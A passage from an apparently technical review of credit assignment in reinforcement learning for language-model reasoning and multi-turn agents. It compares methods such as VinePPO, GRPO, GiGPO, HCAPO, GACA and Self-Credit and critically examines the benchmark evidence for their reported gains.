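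The 7-billion-parameter critic was poor at finding such steps. For most of training, it did about as well as chance at picking the best of five possible next steps from the same point in a MATH solution. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution, where the text differs more from its training data. Yet its predictions explained 70 to 90% of the variation in true values, which by the usual measure means it was well trained. A critic can explain much of that variation by predicting which problems the model tends to solve, but this doesn't help it choose between five continuations of the same solution.

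VinePPO replaces the critic with an average over new attempts. At the start of each reasoning step, the model completes the solution nine times, and the average reward is the estimated value. The advantage of a step is the change in that value, and all tokens within the step share it. The estimates are noisy. If the true success rate is one half, the average of nine attempts has a standard error of about 0.17, so noise can easily hide a change of 0.2. But unlike the critic's errors, these errors aren't systematic, so they average out over training.

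VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and the gap was larger on the harder problems in MATH. With the smaller model, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time. With the larger model, PPO needed about 2.8 times as many steps and 1.5 times as much time as VinePPO to reach that accuracy. VinePPO saved less time than steps because its extra attempts slowed each step, from 312 seconds to 583 for the larger model.

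Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute VinePPO's gain over PPO to more accurate values alone, but some of it may come from how the two methods use those values. PPO ran with $\lambda = 1$, so its advantages included the randomness of all later steps, while VinePPO's advantages used only the change in value across one step. Either way, the gain comes from better credit assignment, since both methods trained on the same number of solutions with the same reward.

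Better credit assignment also allowed more exploration. VinePPO learned faster when the researchers raised the temperature to make the larger model's solutions more varied. PPO did not benefit, and its training broke down at the highest setting. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that PPO's critic could not accurately value the wider range of partial solutions.

*Back to Basics* and *VinePPO* both start from the fact that a pretrained model is already capable, but they draw opposite conclusions. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that training can tolerate a noisy gradient. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad and colleagues think that an agent starting from random behaviour should use its computation to gather more experience, while a capable model should use it to make each update accurate. The tasks explain much of the disagreement. A chat reply of 60 tokens gets a graded score for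 its overall quality, to which many tokens contribute a little, whereas a mathematics solution passes or fails, often because of one or two steps. Scoring the response as a whole let developers ignore credit assignment rather than solve it, but VinePPO's lead over GRPO and RLOO suggests that this made models somewhat less accurate on mathematics problems.

### Answers of tens of thousands of tokens

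Kazemnejad and colleagues limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, but reasoning models now write far more. Zhang puts the typical length at about 500 tokens for GSM8K-level problems, and DeepSeek-R1's average at about 23,000 on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Even so, giving every token in a response equal credit remains common. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, defines GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and a single normalised advantage for each answer.

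If irrelevant tokens all add the same amount of noise, going from 500 tokens to 23,000 multiplies the variance of that noise by 46, so training would need about 46 times as many samples for an equally precise gradient. This is a rough estimate, because many of the added tokens may be nearly certain and add little noise. DeepSeek-R1 shows that equal credit can still produce large improvements at this length. But neither that result nor VinePPO's gains on short solutions show how much computation better credit assignment would have saved.

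Zhang's survey of work up to July 2026 lists 21 credit assignment methods for reasoning, so researchers clearly expect these methods to save something. The survey does not rank them because the experiments differ too much to compare their results.

Accurate credit assignment also takes more computation for long answers. Suppose VinePPO divides a 500-token solution into ten steps and completes it nine times from the start of each. If the completions are as long as the rest of the original, the model generates about 25,000 extra tokens. For a 23,000-token answer with steps of the same size, it generates about 48 million. Doubling the length doubles both the number of restarts and the average length of a completion, so the number of extra tokens grows with the square of the length. Dividing the long answer into only ten parts reduces the extra tokens to about 1.1 million, but then all 2,300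 tokens in a part share one advantage, even if they include both the key idea and a mistake that ruins it.

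## What changes when a response becomes a long sequence of actions?

A 23,000-token answer to a competition problem is still a single turn. An agent takes many turns, writing a short message each time and using the environment's output to decide what to do next. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) therefore distinguishes a task's horizon, the number of decisions or actions it requires, from the amount of text a model can process at once.

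### A software repair, turn by turn

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025), the agent starts each task with a bug report and a copy of the code. In each turn it writes some reasoning and one command, and the environment returns the command's output. The command might search for a name, open a file, replace some lines or run a script. The attempt ends when the agent enters a submit command. Tests then run on the changed code, and the reward is 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty for taking many turns.

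*When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one training attempt in which an agent tried to fix a bug in Dask, a Python library. Dask divided by zero when a program saved an empty array. The agent reproduced the error, read the shared function that writes arrays, and changed a block size from zero to one. This fixed the reported example, but the function still tried to write empty blocks when other code called it directly. The repair passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests for this bug. It failed the other, so the reward was 0, the same as for an agent that had changed nothing.

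### How long the trajectories are

Zhang reports that agents in one set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, and cites *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for the figures. But *RAGEN*'s four test environments do not include SWE-bench, and its main experiments stop each attempt after five turns, so the figures probably come from somewhere else. The token count also looks more like a limit than an average, because it is almost exactly $2^{17}$, a common maximum for the number of tokens a model can process at once. Golubev and colleagues trained with that limit.

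Other measurements support the turn count better than the token count. Hou and colleagues found that a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 83.7 turns on their software tasks. In *SWE-RM* (2025), 12.5% of software trajectories fit into 32,000 tokens and 88.3% fit into 64,000. Zhang says early RLHF responses were typically about 500 tokens long, without naming a source, and the Reddit summaries of 2020 had fewer than 48 tokens. A software trajectory is therefore roughly a hundred times as long as an early response, or more. However, much of its text is file contents and test output, which the agent did not write and which gets no credit in training.

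Zhang estimates that simulated shopping and household tasks take 5 to 20 turns, navigating websites takes 10 to 30, and operating a desktop computer takes 50 to 100.

### What the one-action description leaves out

GRPO can treat a whole trajectory as one action, just as it does a single response, and giving every part of it equal credit is still correct on average. But several conditions that made treating the output as one action convenient for single responses no longer hold.

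An agent cannot choose a whole trajectory the way a model chooses a single text, because it does not know in advance what a test will print. The outcome also depends partly on chance outside the model. Zhang mentions requests that time out, web pages that change between visits, and code that gives different results when run twice. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times before training and discarded tasks whose results varied.

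The agent's text history also omits part of the environment's state, such as running processes and files it has not opened. This makes it harder to judge the agent's actions. If it spends three turns reading an irrelevant file, it may have chosen badly, or it may have searched sensibly given the information it had. Hidden state also makes it harder to retry from the middle of an attempt. Kazemnejad and colleagues could do this for mathematics solutions by giving the model the text it had already written, but a software agent also needs its files and processes restored. Zhang notes that even resetting such an environment can take seconds to minutes.

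Some actions cannot be undone. In Sokoban, one of the games used by Wang and colleagues, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so pushing a box into the wrong corner can make a level unsolvable. Mistakes in software repair are easier to undo because the agent can usually restore a file to an earlier version, although it cannot take back a submission. Posting to a live website may have effects that no reset can reverse.

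Attempts also take a lot of computing and time. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, Golubev and colleagues sampled ten attempts at each of 300 problems per iteration. Each of the 3,000 attempts needed its own isolated copy of the software environment, and the 128 GPUs could not start the next update until the slowest attempt had finished and its tests had run.

Finally, a late mistake can lead GRPO to penalise many good turns. In the Dask attempt, the agent was right to reproduce the error and read the shared function. If another attempt in its group had succeeded, GRPO would have penalised those turns as much as the faulty repair. For turns that every attempt shares, rewards from the successful attempts roughly cancel these penalties. But if only some attempts take a useful early step, chance partly determines whether that step appears more often among the successes or the failures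 in a batch.

### When every attempt fails

Success can quickly become rare as the number of turns grows. The table assumes that every turn has the same probability of success, that turns are independent, and that one failed turn ruins the attempt. It gives the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail.

| Success per turn | Success over 16 turns | All eight fail, 16 turns | Success over 64 turns | All eight fail, 64 turns |
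|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 19% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 95% | 44% | 1% | 3.8% | 74% |
| 99% | 85% | under 0.001% | 53% | 0.3% |

An agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from the rewards of a group in which every attempt fails. If the agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each turn and tasks take 16 turns, it needs about 130 turns of interaction to produce one group with a success. If tasks are four times as long, it needs about 1,900 turns, or about 15 times as many.

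DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, drops groups of attempts that all receive the same reward, but *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that it does so only after the attempts have finished and the compute has been used. *TRCA* (2026) notes that the attempts in such a group can differ in their intermediate steps, so some may be better than others, but the final outcome cannot rank them. The Dask attempt came from such a group.

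Extra reward terms can break the tie between failed attempts in unhelpful ways. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that rises from 0 at 10 turns to 1 at the limit, which was 80 turns in their second stage. By their formula, a failure after 45 turns scores −0.5, while a failure within 10 turns scores 0. Training on a group of failures can therefore still change the policy, but it pushes the agent to fail sooner.

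The assumption of independent turns is too pessimistic because agents can repair some mistakes. But the group calculation also assumes that all tasks are equally hard, which makes it too optimistic. Golubev and colleagues measured success on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, with ten attempts per task. The last column shows what their average success rate would imply if every task were equally hard.

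| Stage of training | Success per attempt | No success in ten attempts | Expected if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 72-billion-parameter model | 11.4% | 69% | 30% |
| After imitating its own successful attempts | 20.5% | 57% | 10% |
| After reinforcement learning | 39.0% | 42% | 0.7% |

The average combines tasks that the agent usually solves with tasks that it almost never solves, so many more groups fail completely than you would expect from the average. The split was even sharper for an 8-billion-parameter model that Hou and colleagues trained. It solved 342 of their 3,200 training tasks almost every time and the rest less than 1% of the time. If tasks within each of their three difficulty classes were equally hard, only about 3% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures.

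Even so, ordinary GRPO raised that model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.2% to 15.9%, so a small share of informative groups was enough for some learning. That share can shrink during training. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found that groups with equal rewards tended to become more common among agents operating phone apps, which can happen as a policy comes to consistently succeed at some tasks and fail at others.

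### How noise grows with length

Length also makes it harder to learn from groups that do contain successes. Suppose the return is the sum of $T$ independent contributions, one per turn, each with variance $v$. The return then has variance $Tv$, and each turn accounts for $1/T$ of it.

To see what this costs, let each turn add +1 or −1 with equal probability. Take $n$ attempts, half with the good choice at turn 3 and half with the bad one. Their average returns should differ by 2, and the standard error of the difference is

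$$2\sqrt{\frac{T-1}{n}}$$

The difference equals two standard errors when $n = 4(T-1)$, which is 60 attempts for 16 turns and 252 for 64. The number of attempts needed to detect the turn's effect therefore grows roughly in proportion to $T$, and each attempt is also longer. But the same attempts provide evidence about all the other turns, so the agent does not need a new set for each one.

Rare success makes the noise worse. In the earlier example, where every turn must succeed with probability $p$, a single turn accounts for this share of the variance in the pass-or-fail reward:

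$$\frac{p(1-p)\,p^{2(T-1)}}{p^T(1-p^T)} = \frac{(1-p)\,p^T}{p\,(1-p^T)}$$

If each turn has a 95% chance of being correct, one turn accounts for 1/24 of the variance in the outcome of a 16-turn task and 1/487 in a 64-turn task. The share falls by a factor of 20 instead of 4 because most correct turns in the longer task belong to attempts that fail for some other reason. But if a single decision determines the outcome, it accounts for all of the variance, no matter how many routine turns surround it.

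How much length hurts therefore depends on the task. Zhang says at one point that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse at 100 turns than for a single response, but elsewhere that no universal multiplier exists. The second statement is better, since he also argues that a few decisive turns often account for much of the outcome.

He cites Wang and colleagues' "echo trap" as evidence of what noisy credit does over many turns. Their small models improved at first, then fell into repetitive reasoning and lost performance. But this also happened in a task with only one turn, so the number of turns cannot be the whole explanation. In simulated shopping, the most realistic of their four environments, both PPO and GRPO trained successfully. Golubev and colleagues' agent nearly doubled its success rate during reinforcement learning, which is also evidence that equal credit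 can work over dozens of turns, although they still expect such updates to be noisy and inefficient.

### What agents share with robots

Researchers who trained simulated robots and Atari players would have recognized many of these difficulties. Their agents also acted in environments they did not control, sometimes with hidden state, and could make mistakes that ended an attempt. A group of failed software repairs resembles the tied comparisons in Montezuma's Revenge, where an untrained player never scored. A sequence of 64 decisions is also not long by earlier standards. The demonstrations of that game averaged about four minutes each, or about 3,600 actions at 15 actions a second.

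Each action of a language agent is itself a text, so training has to assign credit among turns and then among the tokens within a turn. The turns also differ more in kind than a robot's joint movements do. In one turn the agent might choose its whole approach to a repair, and in the next it might only tidy up a file. The agent also gets less practice on each problem. Ibarz and colleagues let an agent play 50 million steps of a single game, whereas Golubev and colleagues started with 7,249 problems and sampled ten attempts each time they used one. A language agent therefore has few chances to stumble on a solution to any one problem, although what it learns from one repair may help with others.

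Language agents also have two advantages over robots that started from random movements. They can read error messages that explain what went wrong, and they can solve some tasks from the start. A stronger starting model reduces both problems. In the illustration, raising the success rate per turn from 95% to 99% lets an agent take about 327 turns, instead of 64, before its overall success rate falls to 3.8%. It also raises one turn's share of the variance over 64 turns from 1/487 to 1/89, which makes that turn's effect easier to detect.

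Real models have improved enough to matter here. Hou and colleagues trained two models of similar size, one from a newer generation than the other. Before reinforcement learning, the older model scored 11.2% on SWE-bench Verified and the newer one scored 53.2%. The comparison is imperfect because only the newer model reasoned before acting, and Chen and colleagues cite evidence that many reported SWE-bench solutions reflect weak tests or leaked training data.

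Better models only postpone these problems, because developers move on to harder tasks. For their second stage of training, Golubev and colleagues doubled the turn limit to 80 and removed tasks that the agent already solved two thirds of the time. They also removed every task it had never solved, reasoning that these were probably unsolvable. This left 2,028 of the original 7,249 tasks. The filter avoided many wasted attempts, but it would also have removed any solvable task that the agent had not yet solved.

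## Which credit assignment methods are used for agents, and do they work?

Giving every turn of a long trajectory the same advantage is correct on average but inefficient, so researchers have looked for ways to give each turn its own advantage. Zhang counts 31 such methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, for agents or for both agents and reasoning models. He defines them as methods that change how training distributes a signal derived from the outcome over an agent's actions.

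Several of the tests use the same two simulated environments, ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, the agent reads text descriptions of a household and carries out tasks such as finding an object, heating it and putting it away, with a limit of 50 turns. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that matches a description in a mock online store, usually with a limit of 15 turns. In both, the agent is rewarded only at the end.

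### Critics that value whole turns

ArCHer, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains an agent on two levels. A critic estimates $Q(s_t, a_t)$, where the action $a_t$ is the agent's complete output in turn $t$. The critic learns from stored experience by moving each estimate towards a target that depends on the next turn:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right], \qquad A_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

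where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. A policy gradient then trains the tokens within each turn, using the critic's estimate for that turn as their reward.

Treating each turn as an action, instead of each token, leaves fewer actions between the start of a task and its reward. In the simplest version of this update, information about a reward moves back one action at a time. If a task takes 20 turns of 100 tokens each, the information needs 20 updates to reach the first turn, but 2,000 to reach the first token.

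A critic can also assign credit when every attempt at a task fails, because it can apply what it has learned from other tasks. But its estimates may be wrong, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found for critics in mathematics. Zhang reports that ArCHer learned effective policies where PPO with a single final reward did not. Later results are more mixed. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes experiments in which PPO with an ordinary critic solved 80% of ALFWorld tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 78% for GRPO. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 54% and GRPO 73%.

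Researchers still use turn-level critics because the alternative, retrying the task from each turn, requires running the environment again. According to Zhang, a later method called AgentPRM trained its critic with about an eighth of the samples that retrying would have needed.

### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

GiGPO, which Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets turn-level credit from attempts that GRPO would have sampled anyway. Several attempts at the same task often pass through the same situation, such as standing in front of a particular closed cupboard. GiGPO groups the turns that began with the same observation and compares what happened afterwards. For a turn in group $\mathcal{G}$, the step advantage is

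$$A_t^{S} = \frac{\hat g_t - \mathrm{mean}_{\mathcal{G}}(\hat g)}{\mathrm{std}_{\mathcal{G}}(\hat g)} $$

where $\hat g_t$ is the discounted return from turn $t$. The full advantage is $A^{E} + \omega A_t^{S}$, where $A^{E}$ is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole attempt and $\omega$ is a fixed weight.

Suppose four attempts reach the same kitchen. In two, the agent opens the fridge and finishes the task five turns later. In the other two, it opens a drawer, then finishes 15 turns later in one and fails in the other. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a reward of 1 for finishing, the returns are 0.77, 0.77, 0.46 and 0. Opening the fridge gets a step advantage of 0.74 both times, while opening the drawer gets −0.11 in the attempt that succeeds and −1.37 in the one that fails. GRPO would give opening the drawer a positive advantage in the successful attempt.

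If all the attempts fail, all the returns are zero and GiGPO learns no more than GRPO. GiGPO also treats situations as equal when the agent sees the same text, even if their histories differ. HGPO, a 2026 method by He and colleagues, therefore also groups turns whose recent histories match, and does this for several lengths of history. A longer matching history makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer turns to compare.

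*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps GiGPO's groups and changes how much each turn relies on them. Its method, GACA, measures how surprising the agent's output was in each turn. $H_t$ is the average negative log-probability of the turn's tokens, and $\bar H$ is the average of $H_t$ over the attempt. GACA then computes

$$\lambda_t = \min\left(0.5 + 0.25\,\frac{H_t}{\bar H},\ 1\right), \qquad A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^{E} + \lambda_t\,A_t^{S}$$

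A turn of average surprise gets 75% of its advantage from the comparison with similar turns, and a turn at least twice as surprising gets all of its advantage from that comparison. The reasoning is that a surprising output often means the agent was choosing between different actions, so the choice may have mattered.

### Asking the model afterwards

A person reviewing a finished chess game can often see which moves won it. HCAPO, the method that Tan and colleagues introduced in March 2026, tries to get similar judgments from the agent's own model. It builds on a result from 2019 that the value of an action can be estimated from the ratio

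$$\rho_t = \frac{h(a_t \mid s_t, \text{outcome})}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $h$ is the probability that the agent took action $a_t$, given how the attempt ended. If the agent opens the fridge in 20% of all attempts but in 60% of successful ones, the ratio for success is 3, and opening the fridge deserves extra credit. A ratio of 1 means that the outcome reveals nothing about the action.

To approximate $h$, HCAPO adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action the agent took. HCAPO only scores existing text, so it needs no new interaction with the environment and adds about 8% to training time. Zhang's survey incorrectly describes it as generating alternative continuations.

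Tan and colleagues do not divide by the action's original probability. Instead they divide its score by the average score of all the actions in the attempt and limit the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. HCAPO then multiplies it by the discounted return and adds the result to the GRPO advantage:

$$Q_t^{H} = \rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R, \qquad A_t = A^{E} + \omega\,\frac{Q_t^{H} - \mathrm{mean}(Q^{H})}{\mathrm{std}(Q^{H})}$$

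In successful attempts, HCAPO replaces any negative value of the second term with zero.

Dividing by the average makes HCAPO's ratio favour actions that the model considers likely in hindsight over actions that become more likely when it learns of the success. For example, a successful attempt might contain nine routine actions and one clever one. The routine actions have an average token probability of 0.99 whether or not the model knows the outcome, while the clever action's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6 when the model learns that the attempt succeeded. The original ratio would be 1 for each routine action and 6 for the clever one. With the settings that Tan and colleagues used, HCAPO's ratio is about 1.01 for each routine action and 0.91 for the clever one.

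HCAPO still did well in tests, but those tests do not show that the ratio was responsible. Even if every ratio were 1, the added term would reward attempts that finish sooner, because of the discount, and would make the total advantage larger. Tan and colleagues found that success in ALFWorld rose steadily with the weight $\omega$, from 73% to 87% with the smaller model, but they did not report a run that kept the added term and removed the hindsight. The discount might also explain why HCAPO's agents took about 5.8 turns in WebShop while GRPO's took 7.8. Verma and Metcalf used a more informative control for Hindsight PRIOR, which also took importance weights from a network's own predictions, by comparing it with equal shares.

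### Estimating progress and branching

Other methods try to measure how close the agent is to its goal. SPA-RL, a 2025 method that Zhang describes, trains a small network to predict the final reward from the current state. If $p_t$ is its estimate after turn $t$, the turn's credit is

$$c_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

The credits add up to the final reward minus the first estimate. In the failed Dask repair, for example, the estimate might rise from 0.1 to 0.3 when the agent reproduces the error and to 0.6 when it finds the shared function, then fall to 0 when its repair fails the tests. The two useful turns would get 0.2 and 0.3, and the faulty repair would get −0.6. Good work in a failed attempt therefore gets some credit, provided the network has learned what progress looks like from tasks the agent solved.

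Branching runs new attempts from the same point instead of relying on an estimate, as VinePPO did for mathematics. An action's advantage is the average reward after it minus the average over all the actions tried. If three of four attempts succeed after the agent opens the fridge and one of four succeeds after it opens the drawer, the advantages are 0.25 and −0.25. AT²PO (2026) uses a search tree to compute an advantage for each of an agent's turns.

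### What a log can reveal about credit

The main theoretical reason to pay for branching is a short proof by Zhang that a text log may not even reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the environment contains a hidden switch $Z$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the log looks the same either way. The recorded action always equals $Z$, and every attempt succeeds. Write $R^a(z)$ for the reward that action $a$ would earn when the switch is at $z$. The average effect of choosing action 1 instead of action 0 is

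$$\mathbb{E}[R^1 - R^0] = \tfrac12\left[R^1(1) + R^1(0)\right] - \tfrac12\left[R^0(1) + R^0(0)\right] = \tfrac12\left[R^1(0) - R^0(1)\right]$$

The last step uses the two rewards in the log, $R^1(1) = R^0(0) = 1$. The other two, $R^1(0)$ and $R^0(1)$, never occur. Action 1 raises the chance of success by one half if they are 1 and 0 respectively, and lowers it by one half if they are 0 and 1. Both cases produce the same log, so no method that uses only the log can tell them apart.

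Resetting the environment to a state with $Z = 1$ and trying action 0 lets us observe $R^0(1)$ directly. Zhang proves that the average difference in outcome between two branches that try different actions is an unbiased estimate of an action's effect, as long as both branches start from the same complete state and continue under the same rules. The effect depends on the alternative action and on the policy used for the remaining turns, so an action's credit has no single value.

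The proof requires the action to depend on something missing from the log. This can happen when the log comes from people who saw more than it records. But a language agent's only information about the hidden switch is the text it has read. If the log contains all of that text, the agent's choice between two actions is random given the text, as in an experiment. Enough repeated visits to the same text would then reveal which action is better, but in practice long texts hardly ever repeat.

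Methods that match turns by less than the full text can again credit an action for the results of earlier ones. Suppose the task is to cool an apple, and two agents stand in front of the same closed fridge. One is carrying the apple, opens the fridge and soon succeeds. The other hasn't found the apple and walks away. If the observations matched, GiGPO would compare the two turns and credit opening the fridge with a success that came partly from having found the apple. HGPO matches histories, which should reduce this error.

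GACA's developers used restored states to test their assumption that surprising turns are the ones where the choice of action matters. They took two turns from each of 32 ALFWorld tasks, sampled eight new actions at each of the 64 points and completed the task twice after each action, for a total of 1,024 branches. Actions varied more at the more surprising turn of each pair, where two samples differed 18% of the time, compared with 10% at the other turn. But the estimated variation in value between actions was lower there, at 0.17 compared with 0.25, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.36 to 0.20. The test found no evidence that the surprise score identifies the turns where the choice matters. At 47 of the 64 points, all eight samples were the same action, so this trained agent's choice was nearly fixed at most turns.

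### How large are the gains?

Tan and colleagues report that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO's success rate was 7.7 percentage points higher than GRPO's on WebShop (73.8% vs. 66.1%) and 13.8 points higher on ALFWorld (91.4% vs. 77.6%).

These are large gains, but Tan and colleagues copied GRPO's scores from the original GiGPO work instead of running GRPO themselves. The table gives success rates from several teams, which all trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

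| Method and source of the scores | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, original GiGPO work | 72.8 | 77.6 | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, original work | 86.7 | 90.8 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 91.4 | 68.5 | 73.8 |
| GiGPO, rerun by HGPO's developers | 93.3 | 95.6 | 73.2 | 77.8 |
| HGPO | 94.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| GACA | 96.9 | 98.2 | 81.0 | 83.6 |

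GiGPO scored 2.6 to 6.6 points higher when HGPO's developers reran it with newer software, a longer history in the prompt and, for WebShop, twice as many turns. HGPO beat that rerun by 0.3 to 4.9 points. Choices unrelated to credit assignment can therefore matter as much as the method.

HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is too small to mean much, and on WebShop with the larger model it disappears if GiGPO's higher quoted score is used. Tan and colleagues quote 72.8% for GiGPO, while the GACA comparison quotes 75.2% from the same original work, probably because GiGPO has versions with and without division by the standard deviation. On questions that require a search engine, Tan and colleagues report an average of 48.3% for HCAPO with the larger model and 47.2% for GiGPO, but the seven HCAPO scores in their table average 47.3%, which reduces the lead to 0.1 points.

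GACA has the highest scores in the table, but also the most favourable conditions. Its developers trained one model of each size. They trained the smaller ALFWorld agent for 300 updates, evaluated it every five updates and reported the best result. After 150 updates, it solved 92.2% of tasks. In the HGPO experiments, with the same two-turn history and 160 updates, GiGPO solved 90.2% and HGPO 92.8%. At these success rates, one evaluation of 128 tasks has a standard error of more than two percentage points, so these results don't show that either GACA or HGPO is better at an equal training budget.

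The GACA experiments do include something rarer, which is a set of runs that differ only in credit assignment:

| Credit in the smaller ALFWorld agent | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.9% |
| Similar turns only | 84.6% |
| Equal mixture of both | 93.1% |
| GACA's mixture | 96.9% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the turns | 88.5% |

The method in the top row is close to GRPO, but it scores 13 points higher than the usually quoted GRPO result. Longer training, choosing the best checkpoint and other details of the set-up therefore added about as many points as Tan and colleagues attribute to HCAPO.

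The equal mixture still scores seven points higher than equal credit under the same conditions, which is the best evidence in these experiments that comparing similar turns helps in ALFWorld. The evidence for GACA's adaptive weights is weaker. The shuffled weights average about 0.75, and a fixed weight of 0.75 reached 92.4%, so either shuffling hurts performance or these single runs vary by several points.

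GiGPO and GACA may be worth using even if their gains are uncertain, because they add little training time. GiGPO's comparisons added half a second to training updates that took about 371 seconds, most of it for running the environment. GACA's weights added another tenth of a second.

Zhang does not rank the methods for agents, just as he does not rank those for reasoning. His survey of 69 papers is a single-author preprint. Two other researchers independently classified 42 of the papers and agreed on 88.5% of their judgments, which makes the classification more trustworthy but is little evidence about the papers' results. In his audit of those 42 papers, Zhang found gaps in their reporting of whether rival methods had equal budgets, how much computing each method added and how uncertain the results were.

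The tasks are also shorter than their limits suggest. In one sample, the trained GACA agent averaged about ten turns per attempt in ALFWorld. HCAPO's WebShop agents took about six. These tests are short compared with software repairs that take 64 or more turns.

### Searches of about 40 turns

In *Self-Credit* (October 2026), Yin, Yin and colleagues tested credit assignment on longer tasks. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents. Attempts could last up to 100 turns, and agents trained with their method averaged 38 to 39 turns in the final test.

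Searches this long produce more text than the model can easily handle. When the text reaches about 16,000 tokens, the agent writes a summary that replaces it and lists the few turns it considers decisive. Self-Credit uses these lists to adjust GRPO's advantage $\hat A$ for each turn:

$$\hat A_t = w_t\,\hat A$$

The weight of a listed turn depends on which other attempts at the question list a similar turn. Two searches count as similar if the documents they share make up at least 60% of all the documents they returned. In a successful attempt, a listed turn gets a weight of 2.5 if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones list a similar turn, 1 if a failed attempt lists one, and 1.5 otherwise. In a failed attempt, a listed turn gets a weight of 1.5 if at least two failed attempts and no successful ones list a similar turn, but this extra penalty fades to zero during training. All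 other turns have a weight of 1.

The weights never change the sign of the advantage $\hat A$, so a useful search in a failed attempt still gets a penalty. They also cannot help when every attempt fails, because $\hat A$ is then zero.

Yin and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves. SUPO uses summaries but gives all turns equal credit. ECHO keeps selected turns instead of a summary and credits those turns in successful attempts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs. GAIA is a benchmark of research questions, and they ran it on the live web with Gemma4-E4B, a small Google model.

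| Method | BrowseComp-Plus, 8B | BrowseComp-Plus, 32B | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.6 | 10.8 | 23.4 |
| GRPO | 27.7 | 33.3 | 34.3 |
| GiGPO | 26.1 | 38.2 | 13.3 |
| SUPO | 32.1 | 36.9 | 27.2 |
| ECHO | 32.1 | 41.4 | 32.0 |
| Self-Credit | 40.6 | 47.0 | 39.2 |

SUPO is the fairest comparison for BrowseComp-Plus, because part of Self-Credit's lead over GRPO may come from the summaries. Self-Credit beat SUPO by 8.5 points with the smaller model and 10.1 with the larger one, but these gaps amount to only seven or eight of the test's 83 questions.

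When Yin and colleagues changed parts of the method, the smaller model often did worse than it had with SUPO's equal credit. Boosting every listed turn in successful attempts, without comparing attempts, gave 28.9%. Comparing all turns, whether or not the agent had listed them, gave 27.7%. Choosing turns at random gave an average of 32.5%, about the same as SUPO. The other figures seem to come from single evaluations, since each matches a whole number of questions. Still, they suggest that assigning credit poorly can be worse than assigning it equally.

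The results for GiGPO come closest to an independent replication, and they are discouraging. It beat GRPO by almost five points with the larger Qwen model and fell slightly behind with the smaller one. On GAIA, it did much worse than GRPO and worse than the untrained model. Researchers have little reason to tune a rival's method carefully, but there are also good reasons why GiGPO might not transfer. It compares turns that have the same observation, and in ALFWorld about 96% of the turns in one sample had such a match. The same situation rarely recurs in open-ended searches, so Self-Credit matches turns by what they found instead. GiGPO's discount also discourages long searches, since with $\gamma = 0.95$ a success 40 turns later counts for only 13% of its value. The smaller model trained with GiGPO averaged under seven turns and never opened a document that contained the answer.

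ECHO is the only method in these comparisons whose agents averaged more than 50 turns. With the smaller model, they took about 63 turns per question and answered the same number correctly as SUPO's agents, which took about 13. With the larger model, ECHO averaged 46 turns and beat SUPO by 4.5 points, about as much as SUPO's own runs varied.

So far, it looks as though agents can learn without better credit assignment but learn faster with it. In ALFWorld, equal credit reached 85.9% after 300 updates, close to what GiGPO first reported after 150. In the longer searches, plain GRPO still raised the larger model from 10.8% to 33.3%. Self-Credit's lead suggests the benefit could grow with task length, but Yin and colleagues stopped all their BrowseComp-Plus runs after 115 updates, and equal credit might have caught up with more training. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion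 parameters, and these methods may help stronger models less.

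## Can training reach behaviour that the pretrained model almost never shows?

Credit assignment methods learn from the attempts an agent makes, so they cannot reinforce a good solution that appears in none of them. It therefore matters whether reinforcement learning can make behaviour common when the starting model shows it once in ten thousand attempts. Researchers first argued about this for mathematics and programming problems, then tested it on agents. Their studies measure success with verifiable rewards, so the results are about finding behaviour that passes a check, and provide little evidence about finding behaviour that a judge would prefer.

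### Pass@k as a test of exploration

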